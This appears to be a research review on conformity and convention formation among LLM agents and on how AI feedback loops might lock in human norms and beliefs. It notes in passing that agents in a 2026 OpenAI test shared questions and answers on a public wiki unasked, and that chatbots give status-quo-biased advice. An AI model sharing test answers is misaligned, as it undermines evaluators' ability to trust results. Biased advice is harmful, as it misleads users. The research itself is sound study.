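The University of Konstanz paper *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports that all ten models tended to follow the majority, although in the preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned slightly against small majorities. The experiments show that some models are conformist copiers when their only information is a list of choices. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but later work found the same pattern in newer ones.

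### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents can settle on one option without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired agents at random from groups of 24 and asked each to pick one of ten letters. A pair gained points for matching and lost points otherwise. Agents remembered only their last five encounters and did not know that they belonged to a group. The groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, in most cases within 15 rounds.

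Agents can reach agreement without conformist copying. In a version of the experiment with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a letter that had just matched their partner's and switched after a mismatch, so their second choice was nearly always their first partner's letter. Copying one random partner is proportional copying, which can eventually lead a group of 24 to all use the same letter by chance. A group of 200 would need about eight times as many rounds to agree this way, but Ashery and colleagues found that larger groups settled at a similar speed. Chance therefore doesn't fully explain the agreement, and either the way agents used their longer memories or a preference for particular letters must also have contributed.

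Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M developed a preference for M. They chose it 50.8% of the time at first, which was not significantly different from an even split, and 56.3% of the time by their third encounter. Once they had a history, they responded differently to the two letters, a content bias that testing an agent without a history would miss.

The researchers then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. In Llama 3.1 groups, agreement on the weaker letter collapsed without any committed agents. Language models evidently have no general tipping point, and how well a convention resists change depends on its content as well as on how many agents hold it.

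### Groups that settle on what their members would reject

Most of the same team extended the game to pairs of words with social meaning in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They compared the choices of single agents with those of groups. Interaction sometimes amplified an existing preference and sometimes created or reversed one. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 98% with 100, and 100% with 1,000.

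In a simple conformist model that starts near an even split, some groups end up with one variant and some with the other. In this study, large groups of the same language model that reached agreement all chose the same word, which suggests a content bias shaped by interaction. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

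De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied the contest between majority and preference more directly. They used the earlier voting set-up with nine newer models, including GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions. Their formula adds a bias, h, towards one option:

P = (tanh(β(m + h)) + 1)/2

A bias of h = 0.4 toward an option has the same effect as raising that option's visible share by 20 percentage points. With this bias and β = 3, an agent in an evenly split group chooses its preferred option 92% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the other option, about 96% of the group will keep holding it, because the visible majority outweighs the bias. With β = 3, a group can remain stuck on the option its agents don't prefer as long as h is below about 0.43. With β = 1.5 the limit is 0.14, and with β at or below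 1 no group can remain stuck.

The simulations matched this theory well. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 90% started with the second, almost every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups chose renewable energy from every starting point. Gemma groups could get trapped in the less favoured opinion for over 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

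Temporary pressure could also change a group's choice permanently. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their minds and later removed them. In the gender example, 35 such agents permanently switched a group of 50, though in some other cases fewer than one for every ten ordinary agents was enough. This is a simple form of lock-in, but the agents had no arguments to consider and did not see their own previous choice, so the result does not establish how often agents doing real work would get stuck.

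### The wiki of June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on timed series of questions about public statistics. Some of the agents shared questions and answers on a small public wiki that others doing the same task could read. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Four independent researchers published the full record in September.

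*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 1,201 usernames used to write on the task pages. For 17 conventions with two competing forms, it compared each form's share on the page with the chance that a newcomer used that form. If newcomers copy in exact proportion to the shares, plotting chance against share gives a slope of 1.

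| Kind of convention | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Typing habits | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 | 0.23 |

All three slopes are a little below 1, so the copying was close to proportional and not conformist. Usernames spread in a similar way. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put it in theirs.

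The floors come from the rule that the researchers fitted to these choices. If ρ is the share of form A in view, the chance of writing A is

P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

The floor μA is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μB is the chance that it writes B when it sees only A. Both floors reflect the model's own tendencies. For example, agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The floors are small for coined names, because an agent is unlikely to write one it hasn't seen.

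Suppose μA is 0.20 and μB is 0.08. An agent then writes A 20% of the time on a page that contains only B and 92% of the time on a page that contains only A. The average stops changing when P(A) equals ρ, at μA/(μA + μB), or 71%. This long-run average depends only on the agents' habits, not on the starting point. Claidière and his colleagues found a similar mixture of copying and preference in their zoo visitors.

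A page can take a long time to reach that average, which gives an advantage to whoever writes first. If the first note on a page uses A, the page starts at 100% A. The rule implies that after 20 uses, about 79% of the initial gap from the long-run average would remain for coined names, whose floors add up to 0.09, compared with 47% for typing habits. Planting a new term would therefore have a more lasting effect than changing how the agents used capitals.

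The same process makes each page fairly uniform and different from the others. Agents copied mainly from the page they were writing on. When the majority form on that page differed from the one in recent edits elsewhere, they followed the page 72% of the time. Half of the pages received all their edits within about an hour, so many stopped growing before the early differences could fade. Proportional copying on the wiki produced temporary differences, whereas conformity in Boyd and Richerson's model can preserve group differences indefinitely.

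The record shows what was on the page but not what each agent read, and some agents may have used several names. Agents doing the same task might also have arrived at the same wording independently. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a related episode in which agents' conventions spread by imitation but sometimes arose independently. Matches that arose independently would make copying look stronger than it was, so they do not undermine the finding that copying was not conformist.

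A weak conformist bias is harder to rule out because De Marzo and colleagues fitted straight lines without comparing them with S-shaped curves. If shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a straight line fitted to Boyd and Richerson's curve at D = 0.5 has a slope of only 1.1, and the agents' habits could lower that slope below 1. But the points De Marzo and colleagues plotted lie close to the diagonal, which makes a majority force of 2 or 3 unlikely.

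### Why the wiki agents copied differently

In the voting experiments, β was higher for more capable models and usually for smaller groups. The wiki agents were presumably newer than the models in the first of those experiments, and they often saw only a few examples. Both differences should have made them more conformist, so something else probably explains why they were not.

The most likely cause is the difference in what the agents saw and had to do. In the voting experiments, the prompt contained little besides a list of choices, and the agent had to name one. The wiki agents were looking for information to help with a test, and they picked up wording along with it. An agent that takes its wording from whichever note it happens to use will copy wordings in proportion to how common they are, without counting them. The human evidence shows a similar divide between experiments that display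 a tally and studies of everyday settings. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had warned that conformity might look different outside controlled tests, where social pressure can be subtler.

Incentives explain the difference less easily. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo said goals or rewards should make coordination easier than in his minimal set-up. The wiki agents had a goal and a reason to write in terms others would understand, yet they did not copy majorities disproportionately.

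Temperature could also matter. The 2026 opinion simulations used a low temperature of 0.2. For a one-word answer to a fixed prompt, raising it to 1 would divide β by five. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no significant difference between 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in two models, though they did not test 1. To compare the two formats directly, a study could show one model the same 60/40 split at the same temperature, once as a list of votes and once scattered through a page that it has to edit.

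## Since 2025: whether norms become fixed when people learn from AI

In the voting simulations, some groups of AI agents got stuck on an option their members would not have chosen alone. Since 2025, researchers have asked whether people who learn from AI could similarly get stuck on a belief or norm.

A norm is locked in when alternatives can no longer displace it. A norm can last a long time without being locked in. Swedes drove on the left until September 1967, and no driver could have changed that by switching sides alone, but the government changed it in a single day. To demonstrate lock-in, researchers would have to find that alternatives appeared and failed, since a norm may also stay common because nobody tried anything else.

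### The barrier to a rare norm

In Boyd and Richerson's model, a rare norm keeps only a fraction 1 − D of its share each round. Suppose the new norm is better than the old one, and this multiplies its odds against the old norm by 1 + s each round. While it is rare, its share then changes by a factor of (1 − D)(1 + s), and it grows only if

s > D/(1 − D)

When people copy proportionally, D is zero and any advantage is enough for a new norm to spread. With D = 0.2, the advantage s must exceed 0.25. With D = 0.5, s must exceed 1, so the new norm has to be more than twice as attractive as the old one.

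A norm that already has many followers faces a lower barrier. With D = 0.5 and s = 0.25, the new norm takes over if it starts with more than about 29% of the population, and dies out if it starts with less. Conformity therefore prevents a new norm from spreading gradually from a small start, but a large enough group can still displace the old norm by switching together.

A language model could create such a barrier even if nobody is conformist. Suppose people take 30% of their cues from a model that squares each norm's share, as in the earlier example with a temperature of 0.5, and copy one another proportionally for the other 70%. Squaring turns a 1% share into about 0.01%, so rare norms hardly ever appear in the model's output. A rare norm therefore keeps only about 70% of its share each round and needs an advantage of more than 0.43 to spread. A newspaper that left out rare views would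 have the same effect if people took as many of their cues from it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose a different mechanism. In their model, a number of users and one language model try to estimate an unknown quantity. There are N participants in all, so N − 1 of them are users. Each round works as follows:

1. Every participant takes a noisy measurement. The average of a participant's own measurements is their private belief, and their confidence in it grows in proportion to the number of measurements.
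2. Each user reports a combined belief to the language model. This is a weighted average of the private belief and what the language model last told the user, with more weight on whichever carries more confidence.
3. The language model pools these reports with its own measurements, after multiplying each user's stated confidence by λ₁.
4. Each user adds the pooled result to their private belief, after multiplying the language model's stated confidence by λ₂. Users do not talk to one another.

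Users mistakenly treat the language model's belief as independent evidence, although it contains what they told it earlier. The language model likewise treats the users' reports as independent of its own output. Each counts the same evidence twice and passes the result to the other, which counts it again.

If every user reports one unit of confidence, the language model adds up (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each user gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this product is below 1, the echo fades. When it is above 1, the echo grows on every trip, so the threshold is

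(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 100 users and one language model, N is 101, and the system reaches the threshold when both trust factors are 0.1. If both are 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and after ten round trips between the users and the model, an early measurement carries about a million times its original confidence. The confidence from users' own measurements has grown only in proportion to the number of rounds, so new evidence has almost no effect on the belief.

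Qiu and colleagues conclude that beliefs have zero chance of converging on the truth above the threshold and are certain to converge on it at or below the threshold. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private belief, but this must be a slip, because the proof concerns the combined belief and the average of a user's own measurements approaches the truth on either side of the threshold.

In this theorem, a belief is "false" if it is not exactly right. With 100 users and both trust factors at 0.2, the equations imply that the frozen belief would typically differ from the truth by less than a tenth of the typical error in one measurement, because it pools all users' early measurements. The danger is greater if the early measurements share a bias, because better evidence would arrive too late to correct it.

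This is double counting, not conformist copying. Beliefs in the model change by averaging, and nobody gives a view extra weight because it is common. Either process could fix a belief or norm in a population without the other.

### Tests of the lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and his co-authors first simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for young people and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, the agents consulted the authority, which had access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own. Another model rated every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.9 or 0.1.

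The simulation does not illustrate the mathematical model very well. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9, but averaging alone would have left them near the middle. The instructions may have contributed to the shift, because they told agents to take an unambiguous stance and said that the authority had expertise. The language model may also have had its own preferences or followed the majority. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulation could not test whether evidence would have changed their opinions once they agreed.

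The second test used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related subjects, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

The variety of these concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4, but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward on each of the three dates when the website switched to an updated model, though on several other measures of variety the third change was unclear. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other factors. Variety fell after updates in all six versions of this analysis, but only two of the results were statistically significant,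 and the result for the researchers' preferred measure was not (p = 0.07).

Qiu and his colleagues call this early-stage evidence. They acknowledge that something else could have changed around the same dates and that they do not know what caused the drops. People can also ask about fewer subjects without agreeing more about any of them, and a drop after an update does not show that the new model had learned from beliefs shaped by the old one. The results are compatible with a feedback loop, but the rise in variety among GPT-3.5 users is hard to reconcile with a general trend towards lock-in.

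### Heavy AI use and the supply of new ideas

To replace a norm, someone also has to come up with an alternative. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI might reduce the supply of new ideas. It extends a 2004 model by Joseph Henrich in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most learners fall short, but a few surpass the person they copied, and the next generation learns from them.

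Two numbers describe the learning. The typical shortfall is α, and the spread of results is β. "Complement" users ask AI for suggestions and do most of the work themselves, which in the main example reduces α by 20% and β by 5%. "Substitute" users let AI produce most of the work, which halves both. If z is the skill of the person they copy, the model's equations give

average learner = z − α + 0.577β

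best of n learners = z − α + β(0.577 + ln n)

The spread matters much more for the best learner than for the average one. This table uses α = 5 and β = 1 as example values and shows results relative to the person copied.

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitute users do best on average, so people who copy successful individuals will adopt their habits. But a population of complement users advances more than twice as fast, because each generation learns from its best member. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, populations of substitute users were ahead at first, but populations of complement users overtook them after 18 generations. Substitute use still prevailed when everyone could learn from everyone else.

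Boundaries between groups can reverse this. The researchers divided 1,000 agents into three groups, one starting without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. When agents looked to their own group 85% of the time in deciding how to use AI, complement use eventually spread to all three. The boundary kept substitute use out long enough for the complement group to pull ahead, and others then copied its more skilled members. Under different assumptions about the effects of AI, agents had to look to their own group more than 90% of the time for this to happen.

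This result doesn't involve conformist copying. The model also doesn't produce lock-in, since skill can keep rising under substitute use, only more slowly. Zhong and colleagues say that even Henrich's original model has little direct empirical support, and that AI might speed up learning enough to offset the loss of variety. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that this loss has a benefit, because AI turns specialized knowledge into standard pieces that people can combine across fields. If so, Zhong's model leaves out one source of new ideas.

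### Advice that favours existing policies

A new norm may also be less likely to catch on if chatbots advise people to keep what is already in place. In October 2026 the press reported such a bias, citing *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100%. They gave each version to six chatbots, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 answers.

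The chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. In one example, a political staffer was considering a rule to stop wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. When the rule was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

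Part of the gap may come from how the researchers worded the questions. A chatbot that tended to answer "no" would oppose both introducing the new pause and repealing the old one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that tendency in an earlier study, which also found that models favoured inaction more than people did. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) could not confirm a status quo effect. Several effects were small when the prompt stated that the label was random and that switching cost nothing, although this did not rule out a bias. Chatbots may answer as if an existing policy is there for a reason or would be expensive to replace, and both assumptions are often sensible.

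People also have a status quo bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated the same cycling-friendly town layout lower when it was planned than when it was already in place.

Favouring an existing policy is also different from favouring a popular one. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) gives an example from another part of the study. Chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where most new cars sold are electric, than to users in Canada, but in both countries they did so less often than people were buying them. A conformist adviser in Norway would have recommended electric cars more often than people were buying them. Old training data could explain the lag, since electric car sales have been rising.

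A bias towards existing policies would delay a new norm and then protect it once adopted. The study found no clear bias in advice about recipes or home heating, so new everyday habits may not be delayed.

### Reasons to doubt permanent lock-in

Qiu and colleagues name forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data. But in their mathematical model, evidence from outside the loop is not enough, because users keep taking measurements that stop mattering above the threshold. Evidence can break the loop only if people also trust the language model less when it turns out to be wrong. In the mathematical model, trust can change slowly over time but does not respond to errors. A farmer whose crop fails on a chatbot's advice will probably rely on it less the next year. Mistaken norms may survive longer because the harm they cause is harder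 to trace back to them.

Trust may also fall as the number of sources grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. This could remove the threshold problem. If the language model averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the product reduces to λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if users gave the language model's stated confidence more than full weight, no matter how many users there were.

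The influence of a conversation may fade before it can feed back into training. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes the shift in people's value priorities after they interact with language models as temporary. But Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

People may also resist AI's influence on their language. *AI与人* (Liu Xia 刘霞, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a *Nature* article, describes people who avoid words that sound like AI because they want their writing to be distinctive. This anticonformity could preserve rare forms. But people can only avoid what they recognize, and few participants in the co-writing experiments noticed that their assistant was biased.

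In the same report, Alberto Acerbi, the anthropologist who co-wrote the work on S-shaped curves, argues that globalization has reduced variety on some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, but that new cultures keep emerging on a small scale. This is a good reason not to expect AI to make everyone the same. It is weaker evidence against a particular norm becoming locked in, because thousands of new subcultures could still share one language or economic rule that none of them can displace.

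### Change by update

A company can change a language model for all its users at once, so a norm that depends on the model could disappear quickly. For example, everyone in a population with strong conformity (D = 0.5) might follow the old norm and take 30% of their cues from the model. If the provider updates the model to recommend a new norm that is no better, the new norm's share rises to 30% after one round, 48% after two and 63% after three. The provider could then withdraw the recommendation, and conformity would keep spreading the new norm because most people already follow it.

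Users in this example could not have started the change themselves, because a rare norm with no advantage dies out. Only the provider can easily change the norm, much as only the government could move Swedish traffic to the right. The danger is therefore central control rather than fixed norms. Competing providers would weaken this control if they recommended different things. Not every update brings change, since two newer models in the status quo study showed the same bias as the original six.

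### Remedies

If conformity is the obstacle, a new norm needs more exposure than its share of the population would give it. Its supporters could concentrate in one community, where they might pass the threshold locally. Developers could also make models mention uncommon options more often. Liu describes a training method called DARLING that rewards a model for both the quality and the variety of its answers. Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to argue for doing something new.

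Varied answers would not solve double counting, because users could still mistake an echo of their own views for independent support. The remedy is to give recycled evidence less weight. Chatbots could tell users when an answer draws on the opinions of people like them, and developers could stop treating user feedback as though the model had not influenced it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that filtering AI-written text out of training data cannot restore the independence of people whose behaviour AI has already shaped. Qiu and colleagues call for randomized trials, for example with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers. Such trials could measure the strength of the feedback loop before anyone tries to break it.

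Fitting a model to each user is a doubtful way to keep norms from becoming fixed. According to Qiu and colleagues, it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant matches a user's past preferences so well that the user increasingly relies on it, and the assistant then holds the user to those preferences. To avoid this, an assistant would have to keep checking whether the user's views had changed.

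Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organizations and training specialized models on different data, which would protect variety and limit the reach of any single update. This policy helps new norms form, but it can also stop them from spreading. If people within each group are strongly conformist, a better norm that arrives with a few outsiders will die out unless its advantage is large.
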